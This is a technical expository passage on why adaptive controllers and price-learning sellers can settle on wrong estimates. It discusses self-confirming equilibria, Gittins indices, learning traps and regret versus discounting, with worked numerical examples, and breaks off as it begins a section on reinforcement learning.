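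The proof treats the estimates $(a, b)$ and the latest data $(y, u)$ as two arrows. The regulator chooses $u$ so that $ay + bu = 0$, which puts the arrows at right angles. Each correction adds a multiple of the data arrow to the estimate arrow, so by Pythagoras's theorem the estimate arrow can only get longer. The true values (0.8, 2) form an arrow of length 2.15. A regulator that starts with estimates of (3, 3), an arrow of length 4.24, can therefore never reach them, although its gain can still approach 0.4.

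Kumar and Praly (1987), in *Self-Tuning Trackers*, note that the right angle disappears when the output must follow a nonzero target. If the target is 10, a controller with estimates of 0.4 and 1 sets the control to 10 minus 0.4 times the output. The output then averages 20 instead of 10, which shows that the estimates are wrong. In the system without carry-over, only the true values correctly predict an average of 10. Kumar and Praly prove that in more general systems the estimates converge to the truth if the target varies enough. If the target is constant, the controller may not learn how shocks carry over, but it can still reach the best control by using a smaller model that leaves out some of those details.

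### A wrong demand curve that finds the best price

A model can also lead to the right price even if no choice of its parameters makes it true. *On the (Surprising) Sufficiency of Linear Models for Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (Besbes and Zeevi, 2015) considers a seller who fits a straight line to demand that follows a curve. In each stage, the seller charges the price that currently looks best, then a slightly different price, each for the same number of rounds, and fits a line to the sales from that stage alone. The next stage starts at the price that would bring in the most revenue if the line were correct.

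Suppose average sales at price $p$ are $100e^{-p/10}$ and the seller has no costs. Revenue peaks at £368 when the price is £10. If the two trial prices are very close together and there is no noise, a seller who starts at £6 moves to £8, then £9, then £9.50, halving the distance to £10 each time. At £10 the fitted line is about $73.6 - 3.68p$. This line predicts no sales at £20, but average sales there are 13.5 units.

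The line works because a small price change affects revenue through only two things, the current level of sales and the slope of demand. A line through sales at two nearby prices gets both almost right. If $\lambda(p)$ is true demand and $r(p) = p\lambda(p)$ is true revenue, then without noise the next price is approximately

$$p + \frac{r'(p)}{-2\lambda'(p)}.$$

Demand slopes downwards, so the denominator is positive and the price moves towards higher true revenue. The price can settle only where true revenue is flat, which in Besbes and Zeevi's setting is only at the best price. The seller therefore climbs the revenue curve, much as in Kiefer and Wolfowitz's method, except that the fitted line determines the size of each step.

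The steps must not overshoot too far. Besbes and Zeevi guarantee this by requiring that

$$\frac{\lambda(p)\,|\lambda''(p)|}{2\,\lambda'(p)^2} < 1$$

at every permitted price. For the exponential curve the left side is 1/2, which is why the distance halves. The difference between the two trial prices must also shrink, but slowly enough that noise doesn't hide the slope. With suitable settings, regret after $T$ rounds is at most a constant times $(\ln T)^2\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

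In simulations, Besbes and Zeevi tested a version that fits the line to all past sales. They used 500 random demand curves of each of three kinds, with different levels of noise and price variation. After 1,000 rounds, the seller had earned 87 to 95 per cent of the best possible revenue when demand was a straight line, 89 to 97 per cent when it was exponential, and 80 to 96 per cent when it followed an S-shaped logit curve. Using the wrong model therefore reduced revenue only slightly in most cases, and sometimes not at all.

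The seller must be free to adjust both the height and the slope of the line. Suppose the seller knows, correctly, that 100 people would take the product if it were free, and so fixes the line's height at 100 and estimates only the slope, charging one price at a time. The price settles at £6.93, where the seller sells 50, exactly as the line predicts. Revenue is £347 instead of £368, but because sales match the prediction, the seller has no sign of a mistake. Besbes and Zeevi show that with only one adjustable number the price can also oscillate, and the seller may conclude that the market keeps changing.

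Demand may also depend on conditions other than price. Nambiar, Wang and Simchi-Levi warn in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* that if the seller's model gets the effect of these conditions wrong, its estimates can be biased and stay wrong no matter how much data the seller collects.

### Sales that match a wrong belief

A seller whose model includes the true demand curve can get stuck in the same way. Suppose true demand is $1 - p$ and the seller has no costs. The best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 per round. A seller who believes that demand is $0.667 - 0.5p$ charges 0.667 and expects to sell 0.333. Actual sales at that price also average 0.333, so the seller has no reason to change the belief or the price, and earns 0.222 per round.

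The two demand lines cross at exactly the price that the false line makes look best. Many other lines have this property.

| Believed demand | Price charged | Average sales, expected and actual | Revenue per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 - 0.25p$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| $0.667 - 0.5p$ | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| $1 - p$ (true) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $1.333 - 2p$ | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| $1.6 - 4p$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

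Each row is a self-confirming equilibrium. The chooser takes the action it believes is best and is right about that action's results, but it may be wrong about the results of other actions.

A Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016, also allows for choosers whose models are all false. The chooser's beliefs only have to fit the results of the chosen action at least as well as any other model the chooser considers. For example, a shop that assumes weekends are no different may overestimate weekday sales and underestimate weekend sales. It is still in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if its demand line fits the combined sales as well as any other line and its price is the best one for that line. Every row in the table is also a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because each belief correctly predicts sales at its own price.

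The controller for the machine in the earlier example can also get stuck if its objective penalises effort. Suppose the objective is to minimise the average of $y^2 + u^2$, and the shocks have variance 1 and don't carry over. The best gain for the true system is now 0.328, but a controller with estimates of 0.522 and 1 would choose 0.278. Its estimates would correctly predict that each output is about 0.24 times the previous one on average. The average of $y^2 + u^2$ would be 1.145, compared with 1.131 at the best gain. The choice of gain now depends on each of the two estimated numbers, rather than only on their ratio, and data from a fixed gain can't reveal both.

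*Optimal Adaptive Control of an LQG System* (Campi and Kumar, 1996) draws the same contrast. Becker and colleagues' regulator reaches the best control because its only goal is to minimise the variance of the output. Kumar showed in 1983 that when the goal also includes limiting control effort, a certainty-equivalent controller choosing from a finite list of models can settle on a wrong one and never reach the best control. Borkar and Varaiya had published an example of this failure in 1979, for a system that moves randomly between states with probabilities that depend on the control and an unknown parameter.

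The chooser can also get stuck at the edge of the permitted range. In 1976 Anderson and Taylor conjectured from simulations that a chooser steering an output towards a target would find the true values by repeated least-squares fits. Lai and Robbins disproved this in 1982 with an example in which the control converges to the highest or lowest permitted value. A control that stays at the edge no longer varies, so the chooser stops learning what a different control would do.

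Keskin and Zeevi show that the loop can stop learning even if the control has no limits. In their example, the average output is $\theta$ times the control, the best control is $\theta - 1$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The true $\theta$ is 2.5, so the best control is 1.5. If the estimate of $\theta$ is ever 1, the control is 0, the output is pure noise, and the estimate never changes again. An estimate close to 1 is almost as bad, because the control is then so small that the output gives little information about $\theta$.

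Keskin and Zeevi ran 2,000 simulations of this example, starting with a control of 1. In 20 per cent of them, the estimate had settled near 1 by round 10,000 and was still there in round 30,000. They measure the total information about $\theta$ by the sum of the squared controls. If this sum grows without limit, the estimate approaches the truth, and if it stays finite, the estimate approaches 1. They prove that the estimate has a positive probability of approaching 1 for every true value other than 1.

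Changes in the true value of $\theta$ don't necessarily stop the estimate from settling near 1. When Keskin and Zeevi made $\theta$ rise and fall between 2.5 and 4.5, this still happened in 20 per cent of the simulations. When $\theta$ moved steadily away from 1, the output became more informative, and more than 96 per cent of the estimates tracked $\theta$.

### Why small changes in action teach so little

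The chooser may get stuck in Keskin and Zeevi's example, where one number is unknown, and getting stuck can be inevitable when both the height and the slope of a line are unknown. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies a chooser who knows that the average outcome of action $x$ is $\alpha + \beta x$, but doesn't know $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The chooser starts with normally distributed beliefs, updates them correctly by Bayes's rule and picks each action by a fixed rule based on them. Even though the model is correct, under fairly mild conditions the chooser never learns the true slope.

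To learn the slope, the chooser has to vary the action. Let $D_t$ be the gap between the next action and the average of past actions, and let $V_t$ be the precision of the slope estimate, meaning 1 divided by its variance. Late in the process, each round adds about $D_t^2$ to the precision and moves the slope estimate by about $D_t/V_t$ times the random shock $\varepsilon_{t+1}$. If the action responds to the slope estimate at rate $\gamma$, the next gap is roughly

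$$D_{t+1} \approx \left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{V_t}\,\varepsilon_{t+1}\right) D_t.$$

The shock multiplies the gap by a factor that averages 1, but repeated multiplication still tends to shrink the gap. Suppose the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5. One of each leaves 0.75 of the original gap, and 50 of each leave less than a millionth of it. As the gap shrinks, each round gives less information, so the slope estimate changes less and the action moves even less. The factor gets closer to 1 as precision grows, which slows the shrinking, but Kaji and colleagues prove that the gap still closes fast enough to keep the total information finite.

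The proof requires the rule to be smooth when the chooser is nearly certain, and it requires a particular kind of responsiveness. Consider again the seller who charges 0.667. If the seller's belief changes from $0.667 - 0.5p$ to $0.6 - 0.4p$, expected sales at 0.667 stay at 0.333, so sales at that price can't favour either line. But the price that looks best rises to 0.75. The condition is that the action must change when beliefs change in a way that the current action can't test. If $h(a,b)$ is the action of a chooser who is certain that the height is $a$ and the slope is $b$, the condition is

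$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial b} \neq h\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial a}.$$

The factor $h$ appears because, when the slope rises slightly, the height must fall by $h$ times as much to keep the expected outcome the same. Together, the two changes must still alter the action.

For almost every true height and slope at which these conditions hold, the chooser ends up with a wrong slope with probability 1. A seller who always charges the price with the highest expected revenue is an example. Here, reacting to new evidence shrinks the gap rather than producing more variation and so more learning. Such a seller could work out in advance that they will end up with a wrong slope, but not which one.

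This result doesn't establish how large the error will be. In a separate theorem, Kaji and colleagues show that if the chooser starts with confident beliefs close to a false equilibrium, they are very likely to stay close to it. They also simulated 2,000 advertisers who began with identical beliefs centred on the truth. After 5,000 rounds, chance alone had led 56 per cent to overestimate their sales without advertising and underestimate the effect of advertising, and 44 per cent to make the opposite mistakes.

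Rules that aim at a target outcome are an exception. If a chooser always picks the action expected to produce an outcome of $y^*$, then $h(a,b) = (y^* - a)/b$. A change in beliefs that leaves the current action's expected outcome at $y^*$ does not change the action, so the responsiveness condition fails. The gap therefore lacks the random multiplier that makes it shrink so quickly. In one such case, Kaji and colleagues prove that a chooser whose beliefs start close to the truth learns both numbers with probability close to 1. However, this chooser has less need to know the true slope than the seller does, because any belief that is right about the outcome of the current action gives the right action.

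Kaji and colleagues assume that the true line never changes and that the chooser learns only from its own actions. A competitor's prices or an experiment required by a regulator could supply the missing variation. The chooser in Part I also doesn't value information for future use, but the conclusions still hold in Part II, where it plans ahead.

### Ways out of a false equilibrium

The most direct remedy is to keep varying the action deliberately. Suppose the seller facing demand of $1 - p$ alternates between charging slightly more and slightly less than the price that looks best, with a difference of $0.2\,t^{-1/4}$ in round $t$. The difference starts at 0.2 and falls to 0.02 by round 10,000. Once the seller is near the best price, the loss in each round is about the square of the difference. Over 10,000 rounds these squares add up to about 8, out of a possible revenue of 2,500. If sales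 vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the estimated slope falls to about 0.035. The sum of the squares grows without limit as the rounds continue, so the estimate approaches the true slope.

Besbes and Zeevi's seller varies the price in much the same way and finds the best price despite using a false model. A seller who has the correct model but doesn't deliberately vary the price may never find it.

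#### Forgetting old data

Keskin and Zeevi's own remedy doesn't require any deliberate departure from the action that looks best. The chooser holds each control for a window of many rounds, then estimates $\theta$ from that window alone and moves to the control that the new estimate recommends. A weak control gives less information per round, so the window must be longer. In their example, it has to last at least

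$$\frac{\nu \ln(\text{rounds completed by the end of the window})}{x^2}$$

rounds, where $x$ is the control and $\nu$ is a number the chooser sets in advance. With their setting of 250, a window that starts after round 1,000 lasts about 835 rounds at the best control of 1.5, but about 9,200 rounds at a control of 0.5.

If the estimate comes close to 1, the chooser stays with the weak control until it has enough information to correct the estimate. Old data can't prevent this correction. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimates converge to the true value if that value is fixed and isn't 1. In more than 95 per cent of simulations of the same example, the estimate ended within 5 per cent of the true value. The drawback is the time spent on weak controls, and the proof covers only models with one unknown number.

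#### Favouring optimistic models

Many demand lines fit the sales of the seller who charges 0.667. They all predict revenue of 0.222 at that price, so each predicts a maximum revenue of at least 0.222. The seller's own line predicts a maximum of exactly 0.222, because 0.667 is its best price. The seller has therefore settled on the fitting line with the lowest maximum revenue.

Campi and Kumar make the corresponding argument for control. Once the loop settles, the estimated model correctly predicts how the true system behaves under the current control, and therefore its cost. This is the lowest cost possible in the estimated model, but the true system may allow a lower one. Least squares therefore tends to settle on models whose lowest possible cost is too high. In the example, the estimated model's lowest cost is 1.145, while the true system allows 1.131.

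Campi and Kumar correct for this by choosing the model that minimises

$$\text{sum of squared prediction errors} + m_t \times \text{the model's lowest possible cost}.$$

The weight $m_t$ grows without limit, but more slowly than $\ln t$, so it matters when several models fit about equally well but doesn't override clear evidence. The long-run average cost then provably equals the lowest possible cost for almost every true system, provided that the controller observes the full state and knows a bounded set of models that contains the true one.

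Optimism works because it leads the chooser to test attractive models. The seller might switch from $0.667 - 0.5p$ to $1.667 - 2p$, which also predicts sales of 0.333 at a price of 0.667 but predicts revenue of 0.347 at a price of 0.417. At that lower price, the seller would expect to sell 0.833 but would sell only 0.583 on average. Those sales would disprove the optimistic line and, together with the earlier sales at 0.667, reveal the true one. Upper confidence bounds also correct overestimates by testing them, but for options that the chooser judges separately.

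### Testing whether an error can be harmful

To find out whether a settled loop could be hiding a costly error, look for other models that fit just as well:

1. Take the action on which the loop has settled and list the models that predict its results as well as the current model does.
2. Work out the best action under each of these models.
3. If they all recommend the current action, their differences can't affect the choice. If they don't, the chooser has to try another action to find out which is right.

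| Aim | Models that fit the results | Best actions under those models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the machine's output near zero, with free control | every $a$ and $b$ with $a = 0.4b$ | a gain of 0.4 under all of them |
| Same machine, with a cost of effort and a gain of 0.278 | estimates of 0.522 and 1, the true 0.8 and 2, and others | 0.278 under the first, 0.328 under the second |
| Sell exactly 0.3 per round, at a price of 0.7 | every demand line through sales of 0.3 at that price | a price of 0.7 under all of them |
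| Earn the most revenue, at a price of 0.667 | every demand line through sales of 0.333 at that price | 0.667 if the slope is −0.5, 0.5 if it is −1, 0.417 if it is −2 |

Of the last two sellers, only the one with a sales target can safely ignore the slope of demand. The one who wants the most revenue has to account for it, even if both sellers face the same customers and have equally poor estimates of demand.

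The list of models has to include the true model, or at least one that approximates it well near the current action. The seller who fixed the height of the line at 100 would find only one line that fits the sales at £6.93, and £6.93 is the best price under that line, so the price would pass the test. If the seller let the height vary too, many lines would fit, and the best price would differ between them.

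Collecting more data at the current action doesn't help the seller choose between models that make the same prediction there. At a price of 0.667, the false line and the true line both predict sales of 0.333, so the seller can't tell them apart by keeping that price for more rounds. At a price of 0.5, the false line predicts sales of 0.417 and the true line predicts 0.5.

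## Deciding how much experimentation is worth its cost

A seller who has settled on a price of 0.667 could learn the true slope of demand by charging 0.5 for a while. But a seller who believes that demand is $0.667 - 0.5p$ would expect this to reduce revenue from 0.222 to 0.208 per round. The seller would bear that expected loss immediately and benefit only later, if the test led to a better price. A seller who values later payoffs less than present ones may be right to skip the test, even though the current price may be wrong.

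### When to give up on a risky option

Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5, while a risky one pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The risky option is either good, with a success rate of 0.7, or bad, with a rate of 0.3, and at first the chooser considers these equally likely. The discount factor, $\delta$, is 0.9, so taking the safe option in every round is worth 5 in total. If the chooser knew the risky option's success rate before starting, choosing the better option would be worth 6 on average.

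Each success multiplies the odds that the risky option is good by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7, so only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters. Suppose failures lead by one. The chooser now thinks the risky option is good with probability 0.3 and expects 0.42 from the next trial, 0.08 less than the safe option yields. But a success would restore even odds, at which the chance to continue with the risky option is worth 0.53 more than the safe option. A success has probability 0.42 and its benefit starts one round later, so the trial offers an expected future gain of 0.42 × 0.9 × 0.53, or 0.20. This exceeds the immediate loss of 0.08, so another trial is worthwhile. When failures lead by two, another trial would lose 0.14 immediately and offer an expected future gain of only 0.04, so the chooser should quit.

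One can check this by comparing quitting points. A good risky option earns 0.2 more per round than the safe one, and a bad one earns 0.2 less. Let $n$ be the number of trials before failures gain one on successes, and let $g$ and $b$ be the average of $\delta^n$ for a good and a bad option, counting it as 0 if this never happens. With $\delta = 0.9$, $g$ is 0.345 and $b$ is 0.805. Starting from even odds, a chooser who quits when failures lead by $k$ gains, compared with always taking the safe option,

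$$\frac{0.1}{1-\delta}\left(b^k - g^k\right).$$

This is 0.46 for $k = 1$, 0.53 for $k = 2$ and 0.48 for $k = 3$.

Under the best rule, the chooser drops a good risky option with probability (3/7)², about 18 per cent. The belief that it is good then stays at about 16 per cent, because the safe option provides no information about it. If the risky option is bad, the chooser is certain to quit eventually, on average after five trials and a loss of 1. Quitting is then the right choice, although the chooser never finds out for sure. After quitting, the chooser's payoff estimate for the risky option stays at 0.36, while the true average is 0.7 if the option is good and 0.3 if it is bad.

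A more patient chooser continues for longer.

| Discount factor | Lead of failures at quitting | Belief at quitting that the option is good | Chance of dropping a good option | Average loss before quitting a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.826 | 1 | 30% | 43% | 0.5 |
| 0.826 to 0.947 | 2 | 16% | 18% | 1 |
| 0.947 to 0.980 | 3 | 7% | 8% | 1.5 |
| 0.980 to 0.992 | 4 | 3% | 3% | 2 |

With a discount factor of 0.999, the chooser quits once failures outnumber successes by seven, and drops a good option with probability 0.27 per cent. This probability is above zero for every discount factor below one. Battigalli and Lanzani (2024), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, find the same pattern in an example where the safe option yields 2 and the risky one yields 0 or 3. A more patient chooser must be surer that the risky option is bad before quitting.

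### The Gittins index

With several risky options, comparing every possible plan soon becomes impractical. The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins developed in the 1970s, reduces each option to one number. It is the fixed payoff per round that would make the chooser indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the option at least once more, with the freedom to switch to the fixed payoff later. If $R_t$ is the payoff of trial $t$, counting from 0, and $\tau$ is the number of trials before stopping, the index is

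$$\max_{\tau \ge 1}\; \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\delta^t R_t\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\delta^t\right]}.$$

The maximum is over all rules for deciding when to stop. In the example, the rule that achieves the maximum is to stop as soon as the record is worse than it is now.

| Lead of failures | Expected payoff of the next trial | Index if $\delta = 0.9$ | Index if $\delta = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
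| 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The chooser quits when the index falls below 0.5, at the same points as before. If trials of one option give no information about the others, always taking the option with the highest index maximises the expected discounted payoff. The chooser can calculate each option's index from that option's record alone.

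Like an upper confidence bound, the Gittins index exceeds the expected payoff of an option that might turn out to be good. But the index changes only when the chooser tries the option, whereas an upper confidence bound keeps rising while the option goes untried. So once the risky option's index falls below the safe payoff, the chooser never tries the risky option again.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this kind of analysis to a seller choosing from a short list of prices. Sobel states the result for two options with unknown success rates, assuming that the chooser's initial beliefs about the rates are independent and spread over a continuous range. An optimal chooser who discounts later payoffs switches only a finite number of times and then stays forever with one option, which is sometimes the worse one.

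Sobel adds that people and mice in experiments tend not to settle in this way. They keep switching between the options and choose the better one more often. Sobel suggests they may be following habits that work well in natural settings. An option that was poor before may be worth another try if payoffs can change.

### Why even a forward-looking chooser ends up greedy

*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) considers a much wider class of problems, in which one option's results may also provide information about others. It shows that beliefs converge under general conditions, but that the optimal plan leads them to the truth only in some problems.

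Battigalli and Lanzani explain the convergence for a chooser with a finite number of actions and possible models. The chooser always expects tomorrow's belief to equal today's on average, so its beliefs must eventually settle. Once they have, any action the chooser continues to take must have the same distribution of results under every model it still considers possible. Such an action has no value as an experiment, so the chooser must be taking it only because it has the highest expected payoff now.

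An optimal experimenter therefore eventually behaves like a greedy chooser. It may have settled on a better action because it explored when exploring was worthwhile, but from then on it is just as unable to detect errors in its estimates of the actions it no longer takes.

### When cheap tests are enough

With a short list of options, a chooser can't make an experiment smaller to reduce its cost. With a continuous range of prices, it can. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, found that the local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness, are crucial to whether the chooser eventually earns the true maximum. As Sobel summarises their results, an optimal experimenter learns to make the best decision in any of these cases:

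- The chooser doesn't discount, and experiments are essentially free.
- The chooser knows that the payoff function is analytic, meaning that its exact values on any short interval determine it everywhere.
- The chooser knows that the payoff function is smooth and quasi-concave, meaning that payoffs never rise again once they have started to fall.

In the last two cases, testing actions close to the current one is enough to show whether a better action exists anywhere, and such small tests sacrifice very little payoff. Each condition rules out a particular way of getting stuck at an action that isn't the best. Payoffs in the following two examples have no noise.

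The first involves a single peak with a sharp drop. Suppose that one customer arrives each round and that all customers have the same maximum price. The shop knows that they will pay £15, and considers their true limit equally likely to be anywhere in the next $L$ pounds. Raising the price by a small amount $h$ risks losing a £15 sale with probability $h/L$. If the customer accepts, the shop gains $h$ in every round from now on, worth $h/(1-\delta)$. No increase is worth trying once

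$$L \le 15(1-\delta).$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the shop stops searching when the range is £1.50 wide. If customers would pay £16.40, the shop gives up £1.40 per round forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, it searches until the range is 15p wide.

A second peak can also remain hidden. The earlier shop with 20 wealthy customers sells $120 - 5p$ units at any price up to £20 and earns £720 at £12, but could earn £800 at £40. Suppose it thinks that demand might instead keep falling along the same line, reaching zero at £24. Tests near £12 can't distinguish the two possibilities. Charging just above £20 can, but would bring in only about £400 that round, £320 less than charging £12. If the wealthy customers exist, the shop can then earn an extra £80 in every later round, which is worth £720 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. No test is worth its cost unless the shop thinks there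 is at least a 44 per cent chance that they exist. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 4 per cent chance is enough. Rounding off the corner in demand at £20 would make the curve smooth, but the second peak would be just as hard to detect from £12.

According to Sobel, Aghion and colleagues point out that because these conditions are so restrictive, optimal search is unlikely to lead to complete learning. Sobel also warns against acting as if the conditions held when they may not. Someone who assumed that payoffs follow a quadratic curve could test three nearby points, calculate the peak and jump to it, but this would work badly if the assumption were wrong.

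### Prices that reveal nothing

Sales are also noisy, so a small price change may take a long time to reveal anything about demand. Harrison and colleagues give an example with two possible demand lines. The chance that a customer buys at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. The best price is 0.78 for the steeper line and 1.33 for the flatter one. The lines cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy under either line.

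Suppose the seller assigns probability 2/3 to the flatter line being the true one. The average of the two lines, weighted by this belief, is $1 - 0.5p$, and the best price for that average is 1. Sales at this price can't change the seller's belief, so a seller who looks only at the next customer will charge 1 forever. Knowing the true line would increase revenue per customer by 0.044 if it is the steeper one and 0.033 if it is the flatter.

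A seller can also reach this belief from a different starting point. A seller who starts with even odds and always charges the price with the highest expected revenue first charges 0.92. As the belief in the flatter line approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and each sale gives less information. The belief never passes 2/3, so it can settle only at 0 or at 2/3. Its average must stay at the starting value of 1/2, so the chance of ending at 2/3 is 3/4. If the flatter line is the true one, the belief is certain to settle at 2/3, and the seller never learns which line is true.

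McLennan proved in 1984 that the same thing can happen, for some pairs of demand lines, to a seller who plans ahead and discounts later revenue. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) extended the result to choosers with any finite number of possible models and with actions that can vary in several ways at once. They call the settled belief a learning trap, and show that if a chooser who ignores the future can fall into one, then under certain conditions an optimal planner with a small enough positive discount factor can too.

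A very patient chooser would usually avoid such a trap because, as Loertscher and McLennan note, choosing an almost uninformative action is generally a mistake when the discount factor is close to one. In McLennan's example, the optimal price must then jump from one side of the uninformative price to the other. In the example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller with a belief of 2/3 who charges 0.9 instead of the uninformative price of 1 expects to lose only 0.005 per customer, and will gradually learn from sales which line is true.

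### Planning ahead with an unknown slope

Patience helps less when demand could follow a line of any height and slope, because no single price can distinguish all the lines. In *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, Kiefer and Nyarko (1989) showed that in a linear problem of this kind, the beliefs and actions of a chooser who discounts future payoffs and plans ahead converge. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show that such a chooser almost always ends up believing in the wrong slope.

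The model is the one from Part I, with a limited range of actions and normal noise of variance 1. The chooser now maximises the expected discounted payoff over all future rounds, so it takes account of what each action will reveal. The estimated slope still settles on a wrong value with probability 1, for every discount factor below one and almost every true height and slope that meet the regularity conditions. In the examples of advertising, pricing and controlling inflation, these conditions fail only in rare coincidences, such as when the best price exactly equals the cost of a unit.

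Part I proved incomplete learning for smooth rules, under which variation in the action shrinks too fast to reveal the slope. An optimal planner's rule might not be smooth, because the best plan can jump from one action to another. However, Kaji and colleagues show that, near complete learning or near a false equilibrium, every optimal action lies very close to one that a smooth rule would choose. The distance is at most proportional to the square of a small quantity that combines the remaining uncertainty about the average outcome with the gap between the smooth rule's action and the average past action. Differences this small can't prevent the variation from shrinking.

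#### When deliberate variation stops being worthwhile

A rough calculation for a seller with true demand of $1 - p$ and no costs shows why further tests lose their value. Near the best price of 0.5, moving the price by $d$ loses $d^2$ in that round. It also adds about $d^2$ to the precision of the slope estimate, $V$, and so reduces the estimate's variance, $1/V$, by about $d^2/V^2$. If the seller is right about sales at the current price, an error of $s$ in the slope shifts the price by about $s/4$ and loses $s^2/16$ per round. The better estimate is therefore worth about $d^2/(16V^2)$ in every later round. Comparing the total with the immediate loss, $d^2$ cancels, and deliberate variation is worthwhile only while

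$$V < \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}}.$$

The size of the test makes no difference, so the seller can't avoid the problem by running smaller, cheaper tests. Deliberate variation stops being worthwhile when the standard error of the slope falls to about 0.63 with a discount factor of 0.99, 0.36 with 0.999, and 0.20 with 0.9999. A more patient seller therefore stops with a smaller error, but reducing $1-\delta$ by a factor of ten cuts that error by less than half.

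#### A wrong slope usually means a wrong price

In the earlier examples of self-tuning regulators, false estimates could lead to the right control. Here, a wrong slope usually leads to the wrong action as well. Suppose the seller has settled on price $x$, sells $m$ on average and believes the slope is $b$. Raising the price slightly changes revenue at a rate of $m + bx$ according to the seller's belief, and the seller has chosen $x$ to make this zero. The seller is right about $m$. If the true slope is $\beta$, revenue really changes at a rate of

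$$m + \beta x = (\beta - b)\,x,$$

which is zero only if the seller is right about the slope too. The main exception is a best price at the edge of the permitted range. The seller can settle there without knowing the slope, because revenue would still rise beyond the edge.

Kaji and colleagues also simulated optimal planners for 1,000 rounds, with 256 runs for each set of starting beliefs. In the pricing example, the true slope was −1. Sellers who started with an estimate of −1.5 ended with a median of −1.57, and those who started at −0.5 ended with a median of −0.66. Sellers who settled on these estimates would charge about 0.39 and 0.60 instead of 0.50, and would lose between 4 and 5 per cent of the best possible revenue. In the advertising example, where the best action equals the slope, the true value was 1 and the medians were 0.53 and 1.36. With a third set of starting beliefs for the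 advertiser, some runs settled near a wrong slope and others continued to learn.

The simulations use a discount factor of 0.6, so a payoff ten rounds away counts for 0.6 per cent of its value. The sellers also start with precisions of 4 and 8. By the rough calculation above, deliberate variation is no longer worthwhile for sellers this impatient once their precision reaches about 0.3. The simulations therefore illustrate another theorem in the paper, which extends Part I's result about confident beliefs near a false equilibrium to every discount factor below one. They don't show how far from the truth a patient seller with vague initial beliefs would end up.

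### Discounted payoff and long-run average payoff

The conclusion reverses for an infinitely patient chooser. Kaji and colleagues evaluate policies in the limit as the discount factor approaches one, and also by average payoff per round over an endless future. They prove that a policy is optimal on either measure exactly when its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The seller described earlier, who keeps alternating between slightly higher and slightly lower prices, learns the true slope with regret that grows only like the square root of the number of rounds, so that policy is optimal on both measures. But for any fixed discount factor below one, no policy with a positive chance of learning the slope can be optimal, apart from the same rare coincidences.

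Low-regret rules and discounting suit different problems, so neither is a mistake in itself. In the example with the safe and risky options, the discount factor of 0.9 could be the probability that the problem continues for another round. A product might have a 10 per cent chance of being withdrawn after each round, and so last ten rounds on average. Quitting when failures lead by two is then worth 5.53 in total. Holding out until they lead by seven almost eliminates the risk of dropping a good option, but is worth only 5.22. Discounting is clearly right here, because most of the rounds in which the extra knowledge would help will never happen.

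Suppose the same problem is certain to last a million rounds, and later payoffs count as much as early ones. If the risky option is good, quitting at a lead of two loses about 37,000 on average, because 18 per cent of choosers lose 0.2 in nearly every round. Quitting at a lead of seven loses about 530. If the option is bad, waiting for a lead of seven raises the average loss only from 1 to 3.5. A chooser here should care about regret, and would do better still with a rule whose regret grows only logarithmically.

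Regret also distinguishes between policies that have the same long-run average payoff. A seller who wastes the first million rounds and then always charges the best price has the same long-run average as one who charges it from the start, but the first seller's regret is higher by the revenue lost in those million rounds.

The case for the regret criterion is strongest when a little extra variation keeps total regret below a fixed limit. Harrison and colleagues prove that it does for two modified versions of the policy based only on the next customer, in problems with two possible demand models. Any policy that keeps the two models' predicted sales at least a fixed distance apart identifies the true model exponentially fast. The modified policies did so well in simulations that Harrison and colleagues saw no practical reason to look for the exactly optimal policy.

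The choice of criterion matters less when the seller can change the price more often. Suppose the seller facing demand of $1 - p$ discounts revenue by 5 per cent a year. With one price a month, the discount factor per round is 0.996. If the seller's initial beliefs are well calibrated, the rough calculation implies that deliberate variation stops being worthwhile while errors in the estimated slope still cost about 6 per cent of revenue on average. With a thousand price changes a day and the same noise in each round, the remaining loss is about 0.04 per cent. The estimate still never becomes correct, but the seller would gain very little from correcting it.

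## Learning to act over many steps

A shop that charges a bad price today can still charge any price tomorrow. In many other problems, each choice also determines what the chooser can try next. A chess player who loses the queen has to play on without it, and a courier who takes the coast road can't try the mountain tunnel that day.

Reinforcement learning describes such problems with states. In each state the chooser takes an action, receives a payoff and moves to another state, perhaps at random. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The action value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the average total payoff from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards:

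$$q_\pi(s,a) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right],$$

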